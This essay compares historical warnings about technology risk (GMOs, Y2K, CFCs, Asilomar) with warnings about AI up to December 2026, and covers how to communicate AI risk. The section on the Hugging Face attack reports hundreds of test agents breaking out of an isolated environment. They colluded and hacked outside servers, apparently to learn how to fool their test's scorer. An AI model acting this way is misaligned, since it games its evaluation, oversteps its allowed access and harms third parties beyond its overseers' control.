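Neither Americans nor Europeans have always been the more cautious. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, finds that American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, while European rules have often been stricter since. Its main example of American overreaction is the ban on Alar, a chemical that apple growers used. Only the United States banned it, after a campaign in 1989, and according to the paper the evidence of a cancer risk was too weak to justify the ban. Ten years later, American officials were telling Europeans to respect the science on genetically modified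 crops.

Sunstein applies his argument about national costs and benefits to a similar reversal, in which European governments were slow to act on ozone but keener than the United States on climate change. In a 2008 response, Daniel Magraw objected that the two problems are too different to compare in this way and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. The first objection is weaker for sprays, because the product and the danger were the same on both sides of the Atlantic.

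### The same technique in laboratories, medicine and food

In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, allowed recombinant DNA research under safety rules. Twenty years later, many Europeans rejected food made with the same basic technique. The two cases have little else in common, since the food arrived on another continent and just after the mad cow scandal. The choices also differed, because Cambridge could inspect its laboratories, while European shoppers in 1996 could not tell which products contained modified soya.

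Asking the same people about several uses of the technique is a better test. The 1999 Eurobarometer asked about seven applications of biotechnology, including medicines and food. Gaskell and colleagues calculated how strongly support for each application depended on whether people thought it was useful, morally acceptable or risky. When the rating for usefulness or moral acceptability rose by one standard deviation and the other ratings stayed the same, support rose by 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations. For risk, the typical figure was only 0.2 to 0.35.

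Many respondents supported applications they considered risky, but no comparable group supported applications it considered useless or immoral. In group discussions in ten countries, people spoke well of medical uses but wondered why anyone would change food that was already good. A warning about a product people don't want is therefore likely to lead them to reject it, since they lose little by giving it up.

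The survey also measured trust, by asking people whether government, industry and shops were doing a good or bad job on biotechnology. Among people who thought GM food was beneficial, the odds of considering it safe were about 50 percent higher for each step up in trust. The direction of cause is uncertain, because people who like a product may think better of those who sell and regulate it.

### Countries that did little about the year 2000 problem

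Every country faced the same fault and the same deadline in the year 2000 problem. Sceptics such as Quiggin cite Italy and Russia as places that did little and came to no harm. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, draws on a January 2000 conference of programme managers to offer another explanation. When Italy's national coordinator finally contacted the main utilities, they replied, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had been working with the utilities for some time, apparently without anyone telling the government.

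The figure often quoted for Italian spending, £1.6 million, was also misleading. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* explains that it covered only the running cost of Italy's coordinating body. In Russia and Ukraine, some power stations had faults in their automatic controls, but staff could run the plants by hand. Foreign engineers also helped to repair essential equipment there. Italy and Russia are therefore poor examples of what happens without repairs, although this doesn't show that the worldwide spending was worthwhile.

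The comparison is more useful for explaining why organisations acted. Quiggin notes the fear of lawsuits in English-speaking countries, and that the Australian press repeated American warnings within days. But multinational companies made repairs wherever they operated, including in countries where the public hardly knew about the problem. So the risk to the organisation itself probably mattered more than public alarm.

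Repairs were also affordable. Umpleby reports that they usually cost less than 1 percent of operating revenue, so managers could spend the money at once and adjust their budgets later. Umpleby had believed the danger was serious, and the managers at the conference had good reason to defend their work. Still, the low cost helps explain how so many organisations finished on time.

### Reactors and maize in France

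France kept building reactors after the United States stopped ordering them, but this is weak evidence about the effect of warnings, because American utilities would have faced slower growth in demand and higher costs even with a calmer public.

France's centralised government doesn't fully explain why it built reactors despite protests, because the same state refused to let its farmers grow modified maize in 1997. Central control allowed French governments to override public fear, but it didn't give them a reason to. Reactors reduced the country's dependence on imported oil, while insect-resistant maize offered most voters no benefit. The two decisions were also more than 20 years apart, and between them, scandals over contaminated blood and beef damaged trust in officials.

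### What earlier comparisons found

In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021), Loke looked for cases in which scientists or companies restrained a technology with little government involvement. Loke began with 20 leads and examined six cases closely. The two most successful were Asilomar and the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign in 1939 and 1940 to keep discoveries about nuclear fission from Germany.

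In the successful cases, events had made the danger seem plausible. Szilard gained support as war approached and a German bomb became easier to imagine. Loke found no comparable events in nanotechnology, where the attempt at self-governance failed. Four other factors also seemed to help:

- Fear of government rules: the biologists at Asilomar wanted to avoid regulation by outsiders.
- A small field: Szilard could contact many of the leading physicists himself, and four companies controlled 80 percent of the market for synthetic DNA.
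- Gatekeepers: scientific journals could withhold papers, and large drug companies pressed DNA suppliers to screen their orders.
- Eminent supporters: a few respected scientists were enough, even when others objected.

Loke suggests that abstract arguments about distant dangers are unlikely to lead to safeguards on their own. The evidence is thin, because several of the six cases come from biotechnology and the initial review of each lead took only an hour or two. Loke also warns against reading causes into such a small set. A danger can be plausible before it has harmed anyone. Nobody had fallen ill from recombinant DNA, but Berg's laboratory was about to do an experiment that other scientists could picture going wrong.

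Loke studied what makes restraint more likely, but not whether it leads to good outcomes. Szilard persuaded some journals to hold back papers on fission. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed that such papers were missing from an American journal, took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility, and pressed their government harder to act.

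The same article compares how courts and employers treated the polygraph, or lie detector. After the 1922 murder trial of James Frye, a federal court ruled that scientific evidence needed general acceptance among scientists, and the polygraph did not meet that standard. Employers had no such rule, and by 1983 they were giving more than a million tests a year to job applicants and others. Congress banned most testing by private employers in 1988. The scientific doubts were the same in both settings, but judges had a duty to check the evidence and the power to refuse it.

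Visible harm has produced mixed results in other cases. AI Impacts lists the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, after which Congress required tankers to have double hulls. It also lists the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions and may have begun with a laboratory accident. By late 2023, the pandemic had led to no significant change in the rules for risky virus research. The source of the oil was clear, but the origin of the virus remained in dispute. Harm is more likely to lead to a safeguard if people agree on its cause and know how to prevent it.

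The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener has studied dangers so rare that people have no such experience to draw on. In the familiar "tragedy of the commons", people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, but can learn from the damage and agree on limits. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that societies neglect rare catastrophes for three main reasons:

- Unavailability: people judge a risk partly by how easily they can recall an example, and an unprecedented disaster has none.
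- Mass numbing: people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims.
- Underdeterrence: the threat of punishment or lawsuits does little to discourage a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about catastrophic risks, whereas the public usually worries more than experts about nuclear power and GM food. He argues that the best reason for early precaution is that people cannot learn from experience with these risks, rather than uncertainty. He also warns that a precaution can create another catastrophic risk, so governments need to compare that risk with the one being reduced.

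Most of the five cases do not fit Wiener's description well. Reactor accidents had happened before, and researchers could test altered bacteria on mice or run a computer's clock forward. Neglect may therefore be more common for dangers that nobody can test on a small scale than it was in these cases.

### How strong is the evidence for each feature?

The feature with the strongest evidence is a specific, affordable request, because the comparison between sprays and refrigerators leaves few other explanations. The feature with the next strongest evidence is a decision-maker who has to answer for ignoring the warning. This helps explain the year 2000 repairs and the polygraph's exclusion from court, and its absence helps explain why nobody sent the instructions after Davis-Besse. Trust in institutions probably matters too, but the best evidence for it is a correlation in a survey.

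Revisable rules make it easier to agree before the science is settled, as the biologists did in 1975. The method of revision matters too. Under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, a two-thirds vote can tighten existing limits for all parties, but an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. DeSombre reports that by September 1999, 170 countries had joined the protocol, but only 136 had ratified the 1990 amendment and 99 the 1992 one. Revision is less useful against a danger that could do irreversible damage before the rules can be changed.

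There is weaker evidence that a warning is more likely to lead to safeguards when the messenger loses something by giving it. Berg's committee was more credible because its members were delaying their own experiments. But Arpad Pusztai's suspension did not make his warning about GM potatoes any sounder, because a personal loss can show that someone is sincere but not that they are correct. Year 2000 consultants profited from their warning, but companies could check it by setting a computer's clock forward. The messenger's motives matter most when outsiders cannot test the warning.

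How frightening a warning sounds explains very little about whether it leads to safeguards or backlash. "Doomsday 2000" and "Frankenfoods" were both alarming labels, but the first helped start a huge programme to repair computer systems, while the second helped start a consumer revolt against genetically modified food.

Scientific certainty doesn't separate safeguards from backlash and neglect any better. Governments limited CFCs before they knew what had caused the ozone hole. In 1982 members of the American delegation had even said that they would not have banned CFC sprays if they had had the latest evidence. Reassuring evidence can also fail to change minds. Joschka Fischer, then Germany's foreign minister, said of GM food that "it does not matter what research shows", according to The Wilson Quarterly. Evidence still matters for deciding how governments should respond, even when it doesn't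 determine what they do.

Only the year 2000 problem had a fixed deadline for the danger itself, so the cases can't show how much deadlines help in general. Even with that deadline, most organisations waited until the last few years to act.

### What a communicator can choose

People who give a warning can choose what to ask for, whom to ask, whether to accept some of the burden themselves and when to review the rules. They cannot create a cheap substitute, undo a recent scandal or remove a powerful industry, but they can fit the request to these circumstances. For example, Molina and Rowland could not make refrigerators safe in 1974, so they started with hairspray and deodorant.

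The British dispute over GM crops shows how much the outcome can depend on what critics ask for. English Nature asked for a delay, which led to field trials and a separate decision on each crop, while Greenpeace campaigned against the crops as a whole and supermarkets removed them all. The two groups differed in more than their requests, because English Nature had the advantage of being an official adviser. Greenpeace also got much of what it wanted, and campaigners who oppose a technology altogether have little reason to ask for field trials.

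## What have warnings about AI produced so far?

Warnings about AI have led to delayed releases, government testing institutes and a large effort to repair software, but to few binding rules. American politics shifted most in the second half of 2026, after AI agents attacked another company's computers, but by early December Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI, the most advanced models.

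| Date | What came first | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Warning about GPT-2 | Nine-month staged release | Safeguard, widely mocked |
| 2023 | Two public statements | No pause, but new government institutes | Neglect of the main request, some safeguards |
| 2024–25 | More warnings, no disaster | California veto, repeal of a US safety order | Backlash and neglect, with some narrower laws |
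| April 2026 | Warning about Claude Mythos | Restricted access and a search for software flaws | Safeguard, with slow repairs |
| July 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face | Lawsuit, voluntary accord, stronger bills | Mostly proposals |
| December 2026 | Warning about encryption | Faster upgrades | Safeguard, just starting |

### The model that was "too dangerous" to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text a user gave it. The company warned that people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, and at first released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

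Many researchers thought the warning was a publicity stunt. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". Others complained that academics could not check the model without access to it. In August two young researchers built their own version with about $50,000 of computing, so the delay would not have stopped a determined group for long.

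The fear about GPT-2 itself was close to a false alarm, but delaying the release did so little harm that it was a reasonable precaution. The delay's main weakness was that it gave others little to do, since newspapers and email companies could not have fixed anything in those nine months that would have made fake text harmless.

### Two statements in 2023

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

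In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed this one, though it did not commit them to any specific action.

The first letter resembled Paul Berg's 1974 call for a moratorium, but Berg's group was delaying its own experiments. Few signers of the 2023 letter controlled a large training run, and a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind its rivals.

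Governments did respond. Britain put £100 million into a taskforce, and in November 2023 it turned the taskforce into its AI Safety Institute and hosted a summit of 28 countries. The United States set up a smaller institute, and President Joe Biden ordered companies to report safety tests of their largest models. The institutes were useful safeguards, though they depended on companies for access. It is hard to say how much the two statements contributed, because Britain announced the taskforce a month after the first and a month before the second, and ChatGPT had already made AI major news.

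### The turn against "doomers"

"Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who warns that AI could cause a catastrophe. The word became common in politics over two years in which no such catastrophe happened.

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and made developers liable for some catastrophic damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them.

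President Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain and the United States then removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. In August David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the "doomer narratives" had been wrong.

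Two uneventful years were little evidence against warnings that mostly concerned future systems, so some of this was backlash. Newsom's veto is a less clear example, because a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models also took effect in August 2025. Legislators were evidently still willing to act on the warnings, at least when the proposed measures were modest.

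### Mythos and the rush to find flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced it would not release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that such abilities would soon spread. The company gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, early access so they could repair their software first. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

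The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model, according to AM 590 The Answer.

Unlike the GPT-2 warning, this one gave other people something useful to do. Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older AI model two Firefox versions earlier.

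Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 percent. For flaws of every severity, Openwall (2026) quotes 97 patched out of 1,596, or 6 percent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details, which he called "a big problem". Anthropic explained that maintainers were still early in the customary 90-day period for repairs, and that publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Both points are fair, but outsiders still had little means of checking the warning. In June the company extended the project to about 150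 more organisations.

### Was the danger overstated?

Opinion divided immediately. The developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). A sceptic quoted by Marcus suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden", since outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves (*What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*). The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had been accused of being too alarmist, put the chance that the model's cyber abilities had been overstated at 50/50 (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

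The British government's AI Security Institute was able to test Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, with the clearest improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that an attacker needs:

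- Exploiting a known flaw: Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a margin of error from 3 to 13 months.
- Finding flaws: at 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws.

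One test case supports the second doubt. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos found only one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI concluded that the danger was more than hype. Its findings justify the restriction, because turning a bug into an attack takes skill at exploiting flaws. They also suggest that organisations could have found many of the flaws sooner with models they already had. If so, much of the warning's value came from persuading organisations to look for flaws.

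### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They were looking for a way to fool the program that scored the test, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn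 how that program worked.

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called this "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. Researchers had long warned that AI systems might pursue a goal by means their developers had forbidden, and in this case hundreds of them did so together. The attack is weaker evidence for the more extreme warnings, since the agents were apparently only trying to get a passing score.

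OpenAI may also have missed a warning. In September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The case resembles that of the Three Mile Island memo, which reached nobody in time, although the public does not know how specific OpenAI's internal warnings were.

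California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November after the Hugging Face hack. He wants a court to declare the company a public nuisance, change how it operates and take the profits from its allegedly risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and then obstructed the state's inquiry (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

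OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and said the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Still, the suit means that a decision-maker may have to answer for ignoring warnings about AI, which has not been true of most such warnings.

### What the warnings changed, and what the attack changed

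The Mythos warning had put AI testing on the political agenda by May, when more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him to make it mandatory, according to OECD's *Trump Allies Urge Mandatory Government Testing for Advanced AI Systems* (2026). That month Trump called off the signing of an AI order hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. O'Brien (2026) notes that government screening of models would have been a significant shift from his promise to undo Biden's safety rules.

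An order signed in June asked companies to submit AI models voluntarily for testing, California Insider reports. Officials had finished the testing framework by 4 August, according to Gioino (2026). The voluntary tests therefore began as a response to warnings.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first federal bill in the current debate, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as audits, incident reports and risk assessments. On 4 June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

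After the attack, the proposals became stronger. In September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, from opposite parties, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports. By December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare:

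- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions. It could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

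All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The June draft would have overridden those laws, so this change is the clearest sign of movement after July. The attack may not fully explain it, because Democrats also won control of Congress in the November elections.

None of the bills is law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer, and even if it passed, most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

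Trump's position has kept changing. In late July he told a reporter "We're looking at controls", according to *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026). The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later he had six companies sign an accord that promised outside evaluation and board oversight, and he called the accord "morally binding". In November he said he did not mind guardrails, according to Reuters, but then told foreign leaders that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

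The accord has since become somewhat more concrete. A White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It will matter more whether those auditors can stop a release than whether companies meet the deadline.

### A confused week for encryption

The public warnings about encryption in late 2026 included a remedy but were confusing. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic said its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency urged everyone to move to post-quantum encryption immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies.

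Within three days, people heard both that the new standards might have a flaw and that they should hurry to adopt them. Officials also said on Wednesday that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged, cybersecurity shares soared, and even experts struggled to judge the danger.

On Saturday OpenAI and Anthropic explained that there were two separate discoveries. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet today. These weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Monday's attack. The companies said they would finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. A US official said people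 did not need to hoard food.

The final version is much like the warnings that led to safeguards. The companies are asking for a specific upgrade that already exists, and they are bearing the same burden themselves. But they are withholding their methods to avoid helping attackers, so most organisations have to act without being able to check the danger. Explaining on Wednesday which encryption was at risk would probably have prevented some of the alarm.

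### Do companies warn in order to sell?

Sceptics said the warnings about GPT-2 and Mythos advertised the products by making them seem powerful. Critics also say that large companies warn of danger because they want rules that small rivals cannot afford. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" based on fear-mongering.

There is some evidence of self-interest. In 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. But the draft does not fit well with the charge of trying to burden rivals, since a company with that aim would presumably ask for stricter rules.

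Anthropic's stock market prospectus, which leaked in September, described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies selling shares must disclose serious risks and can be sued if they don't, so the warning is weak evidence of marketing, despite appearances.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and had previously worked at OpenAI, gave the most direct reply to the claim that these warnings are marketing. In a post viewed more than 70 million times, he wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, according to OPB, and he said many executives sound calmer in public than in private. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for mandatory outside tests that can block a release,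 which could cost his company sales.

As with the year 2000 consultants, motives matter less when outsiders can test the warning. Independent tests of Mythos supported the central claim about exploiting flaws, but nobody can yet test the claim about extinction in the same way.

### A thousand to one

The number of people working on AI safety is another measure of how seriously people have taken the warnings. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 1,100 people working full time on AI safety worldwide, roughly 600 of them on technical research. Earlier estimates for 2022 put the total at about 400.

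Grants for AI safety research came to somewhat more than $100 million in 2024, by rough estimates. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in American AI companies that year at $109 billion, about a thousand times as much. The comparison is crude because the safety figure leaves out safety teams inside AI companies and government institutes such as Britain's, which gets about £66 million a year, while the investment figure includes companies that only apply AI. Even if the true safety total were five times as high, private investment would still be about 200 times as large.

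The gap has probably not closed since. Early in 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend more than $600 billion that year, mainly on data centres. By comparison, Anthropic offered free use worth $100 million at its own prices for Project Glasswing, which was about as much as a year of safety grants.

Charles Jones's rule of thumb, spending 1.8 percent of national income on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, would come to about $500 billion a year in the United States alone. Divided among 1,100 people, that is more than $400 million each, which they could not use well. Even a hundredth of the $500 billion would be many times what funders spend now, but the field would need to train far more researchers to use it.

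## How should uncertain AI risks be communicated?

A warning about AI should explain how the harm would happen and ask for a specific safeguard. The five earlier cases and recent experiments on AI messages both support this. But it is harder to find a good safeguard to ask for with AI than it was with spray cans, and some people who think extinction is likely argue that a modest request misleads the public.

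### How far do the earlier cases apply to AI?

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption software and genetic engineering. Genetic engineers in the 1970s broadly agreed that their work carried real risks, even when they disagreed about what to do, whereas AI researchers have no such agreement. Vermeer therefore thought a moratorium on AI was unlikely to succeed unless an incident made the danger obvious. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a partial test of this idea, and has so far led to stronger bills but no pause.

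Experts disagree about which AI risks matter most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts could each choose three of 24 risks as their main concerns for the next five years. Only 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. If everyone had picked three at random, about 12.5 percent would have chosen each risk.

AI also differs from the earlier cases in other ways that affect what a warning can achieve:

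- No cheap substitute: people could replace a CFC deodorant easily, but the general abilities that make AI useful also make it dangerous. Some safeguards, such as outside testing, are still cheap compared with building a model.
- Warnings from sellers: AI companies issue many of the warnings and profit from the product, whereas Berg's committee was delaying its own experiments.
- Rivals across borders: developers in the United States and China fear falling behind each other, and anyone can copy a trained model once it leaks. Vermeer notes that American export controls failed to stop encryption software from spreading.
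- Speed: governments took 13 years to get from the first CFC warning to a treaty with limits, while AI companies release new models every few months.
- Possibly no second chance: the nuclear industry learned from Three Mile Island. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, they could not use the experience to write better rules.

Nuclear history can still be useful despite these differences. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that comparing AI with nuclear technology can provide concepts, examples of what to avoid and support for ambitious ideas. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve the American lead. A warning about AI may well fail for the same reason if following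 it would mean that rivals stop while the leader stays ahead.

AI researchers have also imitated Asilomar directly. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only meeting at the same conference centre, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) object that the organisers had financial interests in AI, that prominent critics of the industry were absent, and that the meeting concentrated on abstract future dangers. Berg himself had warned in 2008 that once company scientists begin to dominate research, "it will simply be too late" for the Asilomar approach. The Hugging Face attack has made some of the dangers less abstract, but the objection about who gets to define them still applies.

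### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Blue and Hogan also argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as surveillance and discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news items about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none.

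Reading the catastrophe stories raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes, whichever stories they had read.

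These results are good evidence against distraction in individual readers, at least in the short term. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results don't show what happens to funding and regulation. A regulator with a fixed budget may have to choose between two dangers even if voters worry about both. Some critics add that extinction talk fuels investment in AI, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry.

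### Which messages persuade people?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to choose the most and least compelling of 18 messages about AI. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last. In early 2026, 41 percent of American workers told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

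Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy groups, conclude that appealing to everyday concerns is the best way to build support for AI rules. But their test measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages changed anyone's mind. Worry about jobs may also lead to rules about jobs that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, much as worry about food and water narrowed the American assessment of the pesticide ethylene dibromide.

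A real incident may make catastrophe more believable. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals and recorded their reactions with dials. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second round, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, and this account persuaded both groups. The firm also changed other parts of the script and did not report how many people took part, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

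Participants in the first round supported six specific measures, including a "kill switch" and incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to such measures than to "more regulation" in general. Communicators may therefore win support for a safeguard without first convincing everyone that extinction is possible.

Fear and support for regulation do not always rise together. In an experiment, 1,200 Americans read either a fearful article about catastrophic AI risk, a hopeful one, or a mixture of the two. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, but the hopeful article increased support for regulation the most, partly because it made people more confident that regulation would work. This fits the earlier finding that frightening messages are more effective when they offer a remedy people believe in.

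Alarming articles about AI may reduce people's confidence in safety testing. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, participants were less confident that safety testing works, while the results on whether they feared losing control of AI were inconclusive. The study compared answers before and after reading, using different questions about testing, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group. If the effect is real, a campaign for mandatory testing could undermine itself by frightening people without explaining what tests can do.

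Among the other 718 participants, it made little difference whether the articles described AI in human terms, such as how models "think". The messenger may also matter little for some subjects. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulation among 2,142 Americans, and it made little difference whether the source was a scientist or a journalist. This does not contradict the conservatives' distrust of AI executives, because neither messenger was selling AI.

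### Six parts of a useful warning

A warning should explain how the harm would happen. Programmers who warned about the Year 2000 bug could do this in a sentence. Vermeer found in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail of nuclear ones. But every added detail makes a scenario less likely, and critics who refute one step may dismiss the whole danger. It helps to separate what researchers have observed from what they are guessing, and to mention other ways the same harm could occur.

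Experts should give a probability range and a date instead of saying that something "could" happen. A phrase such as "strong possibility" can suggest a much higher probability than experts privately estimate, as it did in the swine flu affair. Ranges also tend to reduce trust less than vague hedges do. But estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe rest mostly on judgement. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome such as extinction, while other informed people give figures many times higher.

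A range is therefore more useful if it comes with a list of evidence that would change it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) suggests watching whether AI systems begin to improve their own training without human oversight, and whether harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it.

A warning should say who needs to do what, and roughly what it would cost. The best historical evidence for this is the contrast between CFC sprays and refrigerators, and the Engagious groups' support for specific measures is further evidence. But a small request may make an extreme danger look small, and even people who agree about the danger disagree about this objection.

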